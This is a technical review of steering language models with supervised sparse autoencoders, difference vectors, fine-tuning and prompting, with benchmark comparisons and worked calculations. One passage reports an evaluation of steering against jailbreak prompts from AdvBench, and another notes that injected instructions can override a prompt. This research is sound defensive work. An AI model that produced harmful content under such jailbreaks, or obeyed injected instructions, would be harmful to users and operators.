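Transfer to other datasets was poorer. On reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, success rose from 20.2% to 37.8% and incoherent output from 16.7% to 28.7%. On the question set TruthfulQA, incoherent output rose from 9.8% to 41.3%, more than the gain in success. One reason may be that the sentiment vector includes latents that seem to have been picked up by chance from the training reviews. Its largest entry is for negative remarks about film characters, but its fourth largest is for punctuation and its sixth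 for legal injunctions.

Changing several latents together can damage a model's output in ways that tests of single latents would not predict. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed any one of three latents in Qwen, its recipes stayed intact, but suppressing all three left sentences full of placeholder words.

A fixed vector also gives the same push to a text that is already positive. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts each text's code by following the gradient of the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class. With two classes, the direction is again $\mu^+ - \mu^-$, but the push shrinks as that probability approaches 1. However, the method uses new SAEs trained on the queries inside the attention layers, so it loses the convenience of a public SAE.

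### Choosing a latent or training one

Selection is easy to repeat for a new concept. It needs only labelled examples, one pass through an existing SAE and some steering tests, and it leaves the rest of the dictionary unchanged. Selection fails when the SAE has no suitable latent, or when absorption stops the latent that looks right from firing on some examples of the concept. Combining latents reduces this problem. Zhao and colleagues' vector still contains the original difference in means, so it doesn't depend entirely on the dictionary, whereas SAE-SSV can steer only along the decoder columns of the latents it keeps.

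Training with labels provides a latent for the concept as long as the activations contain a usable direction, but someone has to choose the concepts before training and retrain to add another. Steering still needs to be tested, because the label loss doesn't train the decoder column. The output score takes little compute, so it would be a useful first test for supervised latents too.

Härle and colleagues' toxicity experiment comes closest to directly comparing a supervised SAE with selecting a latent after training. They trained their unsupervised SAE only on the small toxicity dataset, and they chose its latent by how well it detected toxicity, without checking its effect on the output. Both choices probably put selection at a disadvantage. The selection studies by Arad, Wang, Jørgensen, Zhao, He and their colleagues don't include a supervised SAE.

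A fair comparison would take one public SAE, choose its best toxicity latent using labels and steering tests, and fine-tune a copy of the SAE with the label loss on the same labels. It would then use each latent to steer the same new prompts at the same relative strength. For a common concept, choosing an existing latent seems the better first attempt, because the trained and existing latents differed little on toxicity even though the existing one was poorly chosen. The case for training is stronger for concepts such as types of personal information, where the public SAE's best latents were much less accurate than G-SAE's.

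## Comparison with steering vectors, fine-tuning and prompting

Choosing a latent and training one both require an SAE, but many other steering methods do not. Härle and colleagues compared G-SAE with four of these methods on Llama3-8B. They did not include ordinary prompting or fine-tuning, and the best evidence on those comes from AxBench.

### Four methods that need no SAE

The simplest of the four is the difference-in-means vector, which the paper calls DiffVec. In-context vectors (ICV) are similar. This method takes example texts that demonstrate the wanted behaviour and finds the main direction in which the activations at the last tokens differ. Both methods add a fixed vector to the activations while the model generates text. Härle and colleagues computed the vectors from 20 to 192 samples.

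PreADD needs a written prefix instead of labelled texts. To reduce toxicity, the prefix announces a threatening and profane conversation. The model runs twice for every token, once with the prefix and once without it. If $\ell_p$ and $\ell$ are the two sets of raw scores for the possible next tokens, PreADD uses

$$\ell' = \ell + \alpha\,(\ell_p - \ell)$$

with $\alpha = -0.6$ for toxicity. Suppose an insult normally scores 1 point above a neutral word, and 3 points above it with the prefix. The new difference is $1 - 0.6 \times 2 = -0.2$. If these were the only two words available, the probability of the insult would fall from 73% to 45%.

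Model Arithmetic combines several prompts and classifiers in one formula. Härle and colleagues used it to penalise tokens that a toxic prompt makes more likely, and added a toxicity classifier with a small weight. This also takes several runs of the model per token.

The table gives each method's SuccessRate, the average of a concept score and a language-quality score from a judge model.

| Method | Toxicity | Shakespeare | Both together | Personal information |
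|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-SAE | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| Difference vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| In-context vector | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Unsupervised SAE | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| PreADD | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Model Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| No steering | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 |

On toxicity, the unsteered model already scores 0.89, so no method can gain more than 0.11. G-SAE gains 0.09 and the difference vector gains 0.08. The table has no margins of error, so this 0.01 lead means little. The two methods are level when reducing toxicity and adding Shakespearean style at the same time.

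Härle and colleagues also had a judge model compare continuations in pairs, and report that it reliably preferred G-SAE's. G-SAE's adaptive weights have no effect when there is only one concept, so on toxicity and on style, G-SAE and the difference vector both add one fixed direction to every token while the model writes.

Among single concepts, the supervised sparse autoencoder has its clearest lead over difference vectors on Shakespearean style, scoring 0.72 against 0.66. PreADD and Model Arithmetic score below the unsteered model on this style, even though Model Arithmetic uses the same classifier that later scores the style, with a weight of 0.01. One likely reason is that this version of Llama3-8B was not trained to follow instructions, so describing a style to it has little effect.

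G-SAE's lead is largest for personal information, where the concept score is the percentage reduction in privacy violations. The unsteered model's concept score is zero by definition, so its combined score of 0.41 implies a judge score of 0.82. If steering left the judge score unchanged, G-SAE removed about 24% of violations, the unsupervised SAE 12% and the difference vector 2%.

An SAE trained without labels achieves nearly half of G-SAE's lead over the difference vector. This is probably because the SAEs weight steering by latent values, so they steer most strongly on tokens that look like personal data, while a difference vector steers equally on every token. A linear probe could provide similar weights for a difference vector, and testing this combination would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the SAE.

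### Why a difference vector can come so close

The near-tie on toxicity is less surprising because, in the simplest case, reconstruction turns the decoder column into a difference-in-means vector. To see why, suppose the supervised latent equals the label $y_i$ exactly, 1 on toxic tokens and 0 on harmless ones, and that only this latent and an offset $b$ reconstruct the activation $x_i$. Training then minimises

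$$\sum_i \lVert x_i - b - y_i d\rVert^2 = \sum_{y_i = 0} \lVert x_i - b\rVert^2 + \sum_{y_i = 1} \lVert x_i - (b + d)\rVert^2$$

The sum over harmless tokens depends only on $b$, and the sum over toxic tokens only on $b + d$. The point with the smallest total squared distance to a set of points is their average. So $b$ is the harmless average $\mu_0$, $b + d$ is the toxic average $\mu_1$, and

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

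which is the difference-in-means vector. In this idealised case, training an SAE is an expensive way to subtract two averages.

With other latents present, the same argument applies to what they leave over and gives

$$d_0 = v - \sum_{j \neq 0} (\bar z_j^{+} - \bar z_j^{-})\, d_j$$

where $v$ is the difference-in-means vector and $\bar z_j^{+}$ and $\bar z_j^{-}$ are the averages of latent $j$ on toxic and harmless tokens. As in the earlier example with informality, the subtraction can remove either an accident of the dataset or toxicity itself. The cleaning method of Zhao and colleagues uses the same kind of sum with the opposite sign, because it amplifies latents chosen for carrying the concept.

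The latent is also not exactly 0 or 1. If it took two other values, only the column's length would change, and G-SAE's steering formula does not depend on that length. If the latent's values vary among toxic tokens, tokens with extreme values affect the fit more, and the column's direction can change.

The loss's normalisation changes the averages too. Härle and colleagues divide each squared error by $\lVert x\rVert^2$, so a token with an activation three times as long counts one ninth as much. For two toxic tokens with activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, the plain average is $(0.5, 1.5)$. The weighted average is

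$$\frac{1 \cdot (1, 0) + \tfrac{1}{9} \cdot (0, 3)}{1 + \tfrac{1}{9}} = (0.9,\ 0.3)$$

which points in a very different direction. The effect is small if activations have similar lengths. Where a few are extremely long, the normalisation stops them from dominating the average, and a difference vector could have the same protection if one weighted its averages in the same way.

None of this proves that G-SAE's columns are close to difference vectors, but anyone with the trained model could check in seconds by computing the cosine similarity between the two.

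### How AxBench works

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts, at two layers each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are automatically written descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE latents. This should favour SAEs if the descriptions are accurate, because each concept then has a latent that represents it.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it. The Gemma model itself wrote another 72 responses without special instructions, which serve as negative examples. The detection test adds harder negatives that use a related word in another sense. Detection scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

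To test steering, Wu and colleagues had the model answer everyday requests from AlpacaEval while the method pushed it towards the concept. A judge model rated each answer for the concept, relevance and fluency, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. For each concept, they tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best on five requests and scored it on five others.

AxBench's scoring is much stricter than SuccessRate. A fluent, relevant answer that lacks the concept gets 0 on AxBench but could get a SuccessRate of 0.5.

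These are the averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
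| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to its activations. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction is placed before the request. To measure detection by prompting, a language model is asked to rate whether the concept is present.

### Good detectors that steer badly

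Choosing the SAE latent by its accuracy on labeled training examples, instead of by its description, raised the detection AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The contrast between detection and steering was even greater for the linear probe, which was nearly the best detector but the weakest steering method in the table.

Jørgensen and Hansen point to a reason in earlier work on brain imaging. The weights of a good detector need not point along the concept, because they also have to cancel out unrelated signals. Suppose a concept adds $(1, 0)$ to the activation and formality adds $(1, 1)$. The ideal probe is $w = (1, -1)$, since formality then has no effect on its output. But

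$$(1, -1) = 2 \cdot (1, 0) - 1 \cdot (1, 1)$$

so steering along $w$ strengthens the concept and makes the text less formal. If formality is balanced in the data, the difference in means is $(1, 0)$ and avoids this side effect. The same argument explains why SAE methods steer with the decoder column and not the encoder row.

The detection task may be fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words reached an AUC of 0.914. Wu and colleagues say this classifier exploits statistical quirks of text written by language models. Rare concepts are harder to detect. On layer 10 of the 2B model, when only about 1% of texts contained the concept, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.71 for the difference-in-means detector and from 0.77 to 0.28 for the SAE latent matched by description.

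### Where a supervised SAE would fit

AxBench does not include a supervised SAE. The most similar method it includes is ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark. ReFT-r1 learns a single vector $w$ from the labelled examples and uses $\text{ReLU}(x \cdot w)$ as the detection score. During training, it also adds $w$ to the activations, multiplied by the average of the highest detection scores in the text. The loss decreases as the model assigns a higher probability to responses that contain the concept, and increases with the detection scores left out of that average.

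ReFT-r1 trains its steering direction by the direction's effect on the output, whereas G-SAE trains its decoder column only by reconstruction. If that column is close to a difference vector, G-SAE's steering score on AxBench should be nearer to the difference vector's 0.24 than to ReFT-r1's 0.54. The selection studies give some reason to doubt this prediction, because SAE latents picked for their effect on the output scored far above AxBench's original SAE results.

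An output-based loss does not guarantee success either. A plain steering vector that Wu and colleagues trained only to make the wanted responses more likely averaged 0.026, the lowest score. They suggest that learning detection and steering together helps. A natural design for a supervised SAE would keep the label loss on the encoder and add a loss on the generated text for the decoder column.

### Later results

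Later work reproduces AxBench's strong result for prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reports a score of 1.079 on Gemma-2-9B, almost the same as AxBench's. Scores for trained methods vary more. On Gemma-2-2B and the same 500 concepts, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA, compared with about 0.64 in AxBench. Different training settings could explain such a gap, so a low score may be due to poor tuning as much as to the method itself.

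The judge's scores are somewhat noisy. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that were clearly about the wanted topic but received a concept score of 0. In a small trial, Danish students were more generous than the judge on some scores, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another.

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used AxBench's scoring for a different task, steering answers towards six levels of thinking, from recalling facts to creating something new. Their SAE-based method scored highest on five of the six. On "understand" it scored 0.950, against 0.752 for a difference vector and 0.907 for DENSE-OPT, which is apparently the same optimisation without sparse latents. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from optimising the steering, and only a little from the SAE.

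Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what prompting does to the activations. They took responses written under a steering prompt, ran them through the model with and without the prompt, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, unlike the constant push of a difference vector. Their method imitates this with

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(w \cdot x + c)\,v$$

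where training determines $w$, $c$ and $v$.

This formula has the same structure as a single SAE latent, with $w$ as the encoder row and $v$ as the decoder column, and it resembles SCAR's steering method. However, a supervised latent is trained to detect where the concept is already present, whereas $w$ is trained to detect where the model needs steering. This difference could solve the problem with surnames, where G-SAE's weights stay low until the name has begun. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method compares favourably with prompting on AxBench.

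Side effects complicate that result. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerScope and used it to test 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, again without a supervised SAE. SteerScope uses AxBench's ratings and also covers knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. Any method intervening on activations that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting did also caused more damage overall. On the 9B model, the version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that acts on all layers raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

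SteerScope also found that trained interventions tended to offer a better balance than directions computed without optimisation, such as differences in means. The concept often still appeared when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, but relevance and fluency fell more than with English requests. G-SAE caused little loss of grammar on most models, but the judge in those experiments did not test knowledge or reasoning, so it could have missed damage to either.

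AxBench and SteerScope mostly measure how well a method adds a concept. Prompting may be less dominant when the task is to remove toxicity or personal information. Both benchmarks also use models trained to follow instructions, which gives prompting an advantage it would not have on the base version of Llama3-8B.

### What each method costs

The figures below come from the G-SAE experiments and AxBench.

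| Method | Labelled text | Preparation | Extra work while writing | Also detects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | None | Write a prompt | Reading about 93 more tokens | Yes, by asking a model |
| PreADD | None | Write a prefix | A second run of the model per token | No |
| LoRA | 72 positive examples | Train through the language model | None, if merged into the weights | Not directly |
| Difference vector | 20–192 samples | One pass over the samples | One vector addition per token | Yes |
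| G-SAE, one concept | Full labelled dataset | 100 passes over the dataset | One vector addition per token | Yes |
| G-SAE, several concepts | Full labelled dataset | 100 passes over the dataset | Encoder and additions on every token | Yes |

The steering prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* average 93 tokens. A service that uses the same prompt for every request can process it once and store the result, so prompting adds little to the computation needed for a long answer.

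Each synthetic labeled example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so the 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent. Real toxicity or privacy labels are more expensive, so a method that needs 120 of them has a clear advantage over one that needs a large collection.

G-SAE needs about 25 times as much computation as a difference vector for the same text, even if its activations come from storage. Most of the extra computation is in training. The encoder and decoder have about 100 million weights each, and a training step takes roughly three times the work of running the SAE forwards, or about 600 million multiplications per token. Over 100 passes, this comes to 60 billion. Nearly all the computation for a difference vector is in extracting activations, and extracting one from block 11 of Llama3-8B takes about 2.5 billion multiplications. G-SAE's training still fits on one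 Nvidia A100 graphics processor, so the extra computation would be acceptable if it produced a clearly better direction.

For a single concept, the two methods require the same amount of computation during text generation. Running G-SAE's encoder for several concepts adds a small fraction to the model's own computation, whereas PreADD roughly doubles it.

Heyman and Vandeputte note that injected instructions can override a prompt, whereas a user cannot remove a vector that the operator adds inside the model. However, methods that change activations need access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial API usually lack.

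Supervised latents and difference vectors can both detect and steer a concept, while prompting can do both only by running a model again to judge the text. On AxBench, the difference vector's dot product with the activation was the best detector on average, and the vector steered better than the unsupervised SAE latents. A supervised SAE takes more compute to train, so it is worth using only if it detects or steers measurably better than the difference vector. So far, the evidence that it does is strongest for personal information.

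## Many concepts, few labels and the cost to reconstruction

G-SAE supervised the most concepts at once on personal information, with 24 in one dictionary. A company moderating a large platform might want hundreds. Each new concept adds only one encoder row and one decoder column, but it needs its own labels, may overlap with concepts already in the dictionary, and adds a label loss that competes with reconstruction.

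### From one concept to 91

*Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders* (Srivastava, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended SCAR from one concept to eight. M-SCAR trains a single SAE on Llama-3 8B and reserves one latent for each concept (toxicity, Shakespearean style and six emotions). Detection AUC was above 0.90 for toxicity and style, about the same as for separate SCAR models trained on one concept each, so adding concepts did little harm to detection at this scale. M-SCAR also steered the model's output towards Shakespearean style and away from toxicity at the same time, though the evidence is a set of sample texts.

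M-SCAR's most striking result is on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful content out of a model. On jailbreak prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the plain model's toxicity score rose from 0.30 to 0.85. With steering at $\alpha = -2.5$, it rose only to 0.45. But toxicity is a poor measure of whether a jailbreak failed, because polite instructions for building a weapon would score low. The score also starts at 0.30 both with and without steering, which is odd if steering suppresses toxicity on ordinary prompts.

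Srivastava and colleagues leave open how many concepts one SAE can hold before performance degrades, and how much similarity between concepts matters. AlignSAE's largest test partly answers the first question. Yang and colleagues used 91 relations, each with up to 90 entities, from FB15K, a set of facts from the knowledge base Freebase. They kept the SAE on layer 6 of GPT-2 and increased only the number of slots.

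| | Result with 91 relations |
|---|---|
| Correct slot has the largest value, training questions | 98.7% |
| The same, averaged over relations | 95.6% |
| Correct slot has the largest value, unseen templates or people | 75.7% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.083 |

Random guessing would pick the right slot 1.1% of the time, so 75.7% is a good result, although about one new question in four still gets the wrong slot. Reconstruction error was slightly higher than the 0.074 in the six-relation experiment.

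The average over relations is lower than the overall accuracy because it gives rare relations the same weight as common ones. Yang and colleagues point to two relations with only four and six training entities. Even if both had an accuracy of zero, they would lower the average by only $2/91$, or 2.2 percentage points, which is half of the shortfall, so the rest must come from other relations.

The 91-relation test measures binding and reconstruction but includes no swaps. In AlignSAE's two-step experiment, most swaps failed even though slot accuracy was perfect, so accurate slots do not show that all 91 could be used for steering.

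### What happens to the rest of the dictionary

Härle and colleagues ran SAEBench on each G-SAE and on an unsupervised SAE trained on the same data. Each cell in the table below gives the unsupervised SAE's score, followed by the G-SAE's.

| | Toxicity | Shakespearean style | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.328 → 0.407 | 0.351 → 0.350 | 0.131 → 0.264 |
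| Cross-entropy score | 0.814 → 0.810 | 0.604 → 0.692 | 0.572 → 0.688 |
| Disentanglement | 0.796 → 0.788 | 0.341 → 0.459 | 0.677 → 0.685 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.276 → 0.310 | 0.194 → 0.251 | 0.219 → 0.229 |
| Spurious correlation removal | −0.055 → 0.045 | −0.058 → −0.091 | 0.079 → 0.074 |
| Absorption fraction | 0.338 → 0.607 | 0.425 → 0.416 | 0.061 → 0.414 |

Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off latents can stop a classifier from using an unwanted cue.

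Reconstruction error with G-SAE rose by 24% for toxicity and doubled for personal information. Härle and colleagues conclude that G-SAE performs comparably on all criteria, which is fair for most of them but not for reconstruction error.

The cross-entropy score for personal information nevertheless improved. Squared error counts every direction of the activation equally, but later blocks of the language model depend on some directions much more than others, so an SAE can make larger errors overall and still preserve more of the information the model uses to predict the next token.

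It is also unclear how much of the extra error comes from supervision. The toxicity G-SAE has only one supervised latent among 24,576, which seems too few to raise the error by a quarter. The Shakespeare G-SAE also has one and shows no increase. The table gives one value per SAE without margins of error, so part of the difference could be variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several seeds would settle this.

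The unsupervised SAEs are a weak baseline, with cross-entropy scores between 0.57 and 0.81. EleutherAI's SAE, which is much better, clearly lost reconstruction quality when it was fine-tuned with labels for personal information.

The absorption row is the hardest to interpret because the table marks higher values as better, but in the work of Chanin and colleagues, a higher absorption rate means that general latents more often fail to activate where they should. Supervision made absorption much worse on two of the three datasets if SAEBench's fraction has the same meaning, and much better if the published numbers are already inverted.

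### Weighting the labels more heavily

Weighting the labels more heavily isolated G-SAE's concepts better but worsened reconstruction. Härle and colleagues give no figures, but a small calculation shows why such a trade-off arises.

Take a mild word in a toxic text. Its label is 1, but suppose its activation contains only a little toxicity, so that reconstruction is best when the latent has the value 0.6. With a label weight $\lambda$, training minimises

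$$(z - 0.6)^2 - \lambda \log z$$

for $z$ between 0 and 1.

| Label weight λ | Latent's value | Label loss | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.160 |

A small weight barely raises the reconstruction error, because squared error is flat around its minimum. Each further step towards the label raises the error more. Beyond $\lambda = 0.8$, extra weight changes nothing because the latent is already at 1. In a real SAE, the decoder and the other latents can compensate for some of the error, so the increase should be smaller than in this example.

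The conflict exists only where the label and the activation disagree. Labeling single words would reduce it, as would using toxicity scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Härle and colleagues instead suggest weights that adapt to the data. This could help when some concepts are much easier to learn than others, since one fixed weight will be too high for some and too low for others.

### Overlapping and correlated concepts

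Concepts in a long list usually overlap. FB15K has one relation for the places a location contains and another for a county's seat, which is also a place the county contains. Because AlignSAE's slots compete, training on a question about a county seat lowers the "contains" slot's activation. This is fine for identifying which question someone asked, but wrong for listing everything that is true of a text. G-SAE allows both latents to be active if the labels mark both concepts. In G-SAE's personal-information data, however, each word has only one label, so a word that belongs to two categories counts as a negative example for one of them.

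A different problem is that distinct concepts often occur together. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested SAEs and sparse probes on texts with controlled correlations between sentiment, subject area and tense. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents. A supervised latent may therefore represent only its own concept while other latents represent that concept too, as the FMS results for G-SAE also indicate.

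For steering, supervising the correlated concept as well can help. Suppose toxicity adds $(1, 0)$ to an activation and informality adds $(0, 1)$, and the dataset contains these texts:

| | Informal | Formal |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless | 10 | 40 |

The average toxic activation is $(1, 0.8)$ and the average harmless one is $(0, 0.2)$. The difference-in-means vector is $(1, 0.6)$, which is more than a third informality. If the SAE also has a supervised latent for informality, and both latents match their labels, reconstruction is a linear regression on the two labels, and its solution has exactly the columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Adding the informality labels therefore removes informality from the toxicity column. This is a reason to label more concepts than one intends to steer. A difference vector computed for one concept at a time doesn't get this benefit.

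Decoder-only supervised SAEs build on this regression and have no encoder. The labels determine in advance which entries of each example's code are nonzero, and training fits the decoder so that these codes reconstruct the activations. As a result, there is no encoder to miss a concept, and the codes are sparse without a sparsity penalty.

Tests of this design have so far used images. The regression would also work on a language model's activations, but text has far more properties than any list of labels, and an unlabelled property that correlates with a labelled one ends up in that label's column, as informality did above. The design also has no encoder, so detecting a concept in new, unlabelled text requires searching for the code that best reconstructs each activation. The design looks more promising for steering than for detection.

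No method can separate two concepts that always occur together. If every toxic text in the example were informal and every harmless one formal, the regression could split $(1, 1)$ between the two columns in any way without changing the error.

### Learning from pairs of texts

Pairs of texts can replace labels if they differ in the right ways. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) trains autoencoders on the difference between two texts' activations, so nobody has to label which concepts differ. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but share a shape and an object.

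If activations are linear in the concepts, everything the two texts share cancels in the subtraction. What remains is

$$\tilde{x} - x = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i\, d_i$$

where $S$ is the unknown set of concepts that changed and $\delta_i$ is the size of each change. A linear encoder and decoder reconstruct this difference, under a limit on the average size of the code. There is no ReLU, since a change can go in either direction.

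Sparsity then selects the right directions. Suppose formality has the direction $(1, 0)$ and sentiment $(1, 1)$. One pair differs only in formality, by $(2, 0)$, and another differs only in sentiment, by $(1, 1)$.

| Decoder columns | Code for first pair | Code for second pair | Average number of active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1), correct | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), wrong | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.5 |

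Both decoders reconstruct both pairs exactly, but the correct one uses fewer latents. Joshi and colleagues prove that this holds in general under certain conditions, so the best solution recovers the true directions, apart from their order and scale. Statisticians call such a model identifiable, which an ordinary SAE is not guaranteed to be.

The method could fail where their conditions don't hold. The most intuitive condition is that the changes must be varied enough. For each concept, the pairs in which it stays the same must together cover changes in all the other concepts. No pair has to change only one concept. With three concepts, pairs that change the first and second, the first and third, and the second and third are enough. But if sentiment and formality changed together in every pair, both decoders in the table would need two latents each time, so sparsity could not distinguish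 between them.

A stricter condition is that the directions of the varying concepts must be linearly independent, so there can be no more varying concepts than activation dimensions. Joshi and colleagues suggest one could build pairs by drawing two texts at random from a dataset. In general text, though, random pairs would differ in far more than a few thousand concepts, and the condition would fail because concepts outnumber dimensions, which is also why superposition exists. The guarantee seems better suited to narrow datasets, such as product descriptions, where few concepts vary.

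Their experiments used final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B. The score below is the mean correlation between the learned latents and the concept labels, with a maximum of 1.

| | Sparse Shift Autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Biographies (Bias in Bios) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
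| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The theory should help most with the simple word pairs in the first row, and there the method even beats a probe that used labels. The probe does better on the four real datasets, by a wide margin for sycophancy and refusal. These datasets came with ready-made contrasting pairs, so the experiments do not test random pairs, which are easier to collect.

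Labels are also needed after training, because the learned latents have no names. To steer gender in generated biographies, Joshi and colleagues picked the decoder column that correlated best with gender labels. Adding this column raised the number of female pronouns at a lower steering strength than adding the Gemma Scope latent did. They added it at the model's last layer, where steering can do little more than make particular next tokens more likely. That is enough for pronouns but may not be for sycophancy, which depends on what an answer says as a whole.

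### Anchoring a concept with 83 labels

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, by Fraser and Wielopolski, still uses labels, but very few. Its method shapes a network while it learns its task, whereas the methods above add an SAE to one that is already trained. Fraser and Wielopolski demonstrated it on a small autoencoder that compresses colours into four or five numbers, with red as the chosen concept.

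Every code has length 1, and a separation term keeps codes from clustering. An extra loss pulls the code of each labelled red example towards a fixed direction, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. Unlabelled colours have no assigned direction. According to *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of the work, about 83 labels among 96,064 training samples were enough, even though the labels were deliberately noisy. This is probably because similar colours get similar codes, so pulling a labelled red towards the fixed direction also moves similar unlabelled colours towards it.

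Removing the part of the code that points towards red suppresses it, so a code of $(0.8, 0.6, 0, 0)$ becomes $(0, 0.6, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction error for pure red rose from 0 to about 0.28. The theoretical value is 0.25, the mean squared difference between red, $(1, 0, 0)$, and middle grey, $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. The error rose less for orange than for red, and lime and purple were unaffected.

Permanent removal was harder because the network had also used the red dimension for other colours, so setting its weights to zero damaged cyan. Pushing all samples away from that dimension early in training, then letting the network encode red there later, solved the problem. Zeroing the weights then removed red and left cyan intact. The push needs no labels because it applies to every sample. Its purpose is similar to that of AlignSAE's decorrelation loss, but it reserves the dimension before the network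 encodes the concept there.

None of this has been shown in a language model. The 0.09% share is easy to misread, because the number of labels needed probably depends on how varied the concept is. Red is one corner of a three-dimensional space, while toxic texts differ in subject, tone and vocabulary. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists the label requirement as an open question, along with the effect of using many anchors at once and the risk that a transformer bypasses an anchored concept through attention or the residual stream.

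The sparse use of labels could carry over to an SAE on a frozen model. One could train the dictionary on a large unlabelled collection and add the label loss only for the few texts that have labels. This would probably need more labels than anchoring during the model's training, because frozen activations cannot rearrange around the labelled examples.

### Replacing poor latents

Concept-bottleneck SAEs avoid retraining the dictionary. Kulkarni started from an SAE with 65,536 latents for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and scored each latent for interpretability and for steering. Only 18.8% were above average on both, close to the 17.0% expected if the two properties were unrelated, so a latent's interpretability barely predicted whether it could steer.

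Many wanted concepts were also missing. The SAE covered 96% of a list of 1,197 visual concepts but only 55% of a list of 7,827 concepts related to its own training images. The method gives each latent only the name that fits it best, so when near-synonyms on a long list fit the same latent, some will appear to be missing. True coverage is probably somewhat higher.

The repair deletes the latents with the lowest combined scores, freezes the others, and adds a small supervised autoencoder for the concepts that the retained latents lack. The new autoencoder is trained to recover the reconstruction quality lost by deletion, match concept labels and make its latents effective for steering. The labels come from CLIP itself, so nobody has to annotate images. Interpretability scores rose by 32.1% and steering scores by 14.5%, averaged over models that generate images and models that describe them.

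The approach should transfer to text more easily than anchoring, because it works on a frozen model and each part has an equivalent for text. Arad and colleagues' output score could identify latents that steer poorly, and a language model could supply the labels. Adding only missing concepts would also avoid some of the duplication seen in G-SAE. No one has tested whether the deletions would harm a language model, or whether labels for whole texts would work as well as labels for whole images.

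### Labels for the next concept

Adding a concept to a supervised SAE takes more than a new set of examples, because each dataset is labelled only for its own concept. Suppose ten concepts come from ten datasets of 10,000 texts each. Labelling every text for every concept would take a million labels, but the datasets provide only 100,000. Treating the missing 90% as negative would teach the SAE many errors, as with the insults in Shakespeare.

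A simple remedy is to leave unknown labels out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\frac{1}{\sum_i m_i}\sum_i m_i\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of concept $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if its label is known and 0 otherwise. A text with one known label then has its full effect on that latent, however many other concepts the SAE supervises. The cost is that correlations between concepts from different datasets go unseen, so the regression that separated toxicity from informality would not work across them.

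Härle and colleagues acknowledge that supervising many concepts can become impractical and propose synthetic or semi-automatic labels. At AxBench's price per example, 144 examples for each of 1,000 concepts would cost less than $10. But the latents would inherit the mistakes of the model that wrote the labels, and someone would still have to check a sample by hand for each concept.

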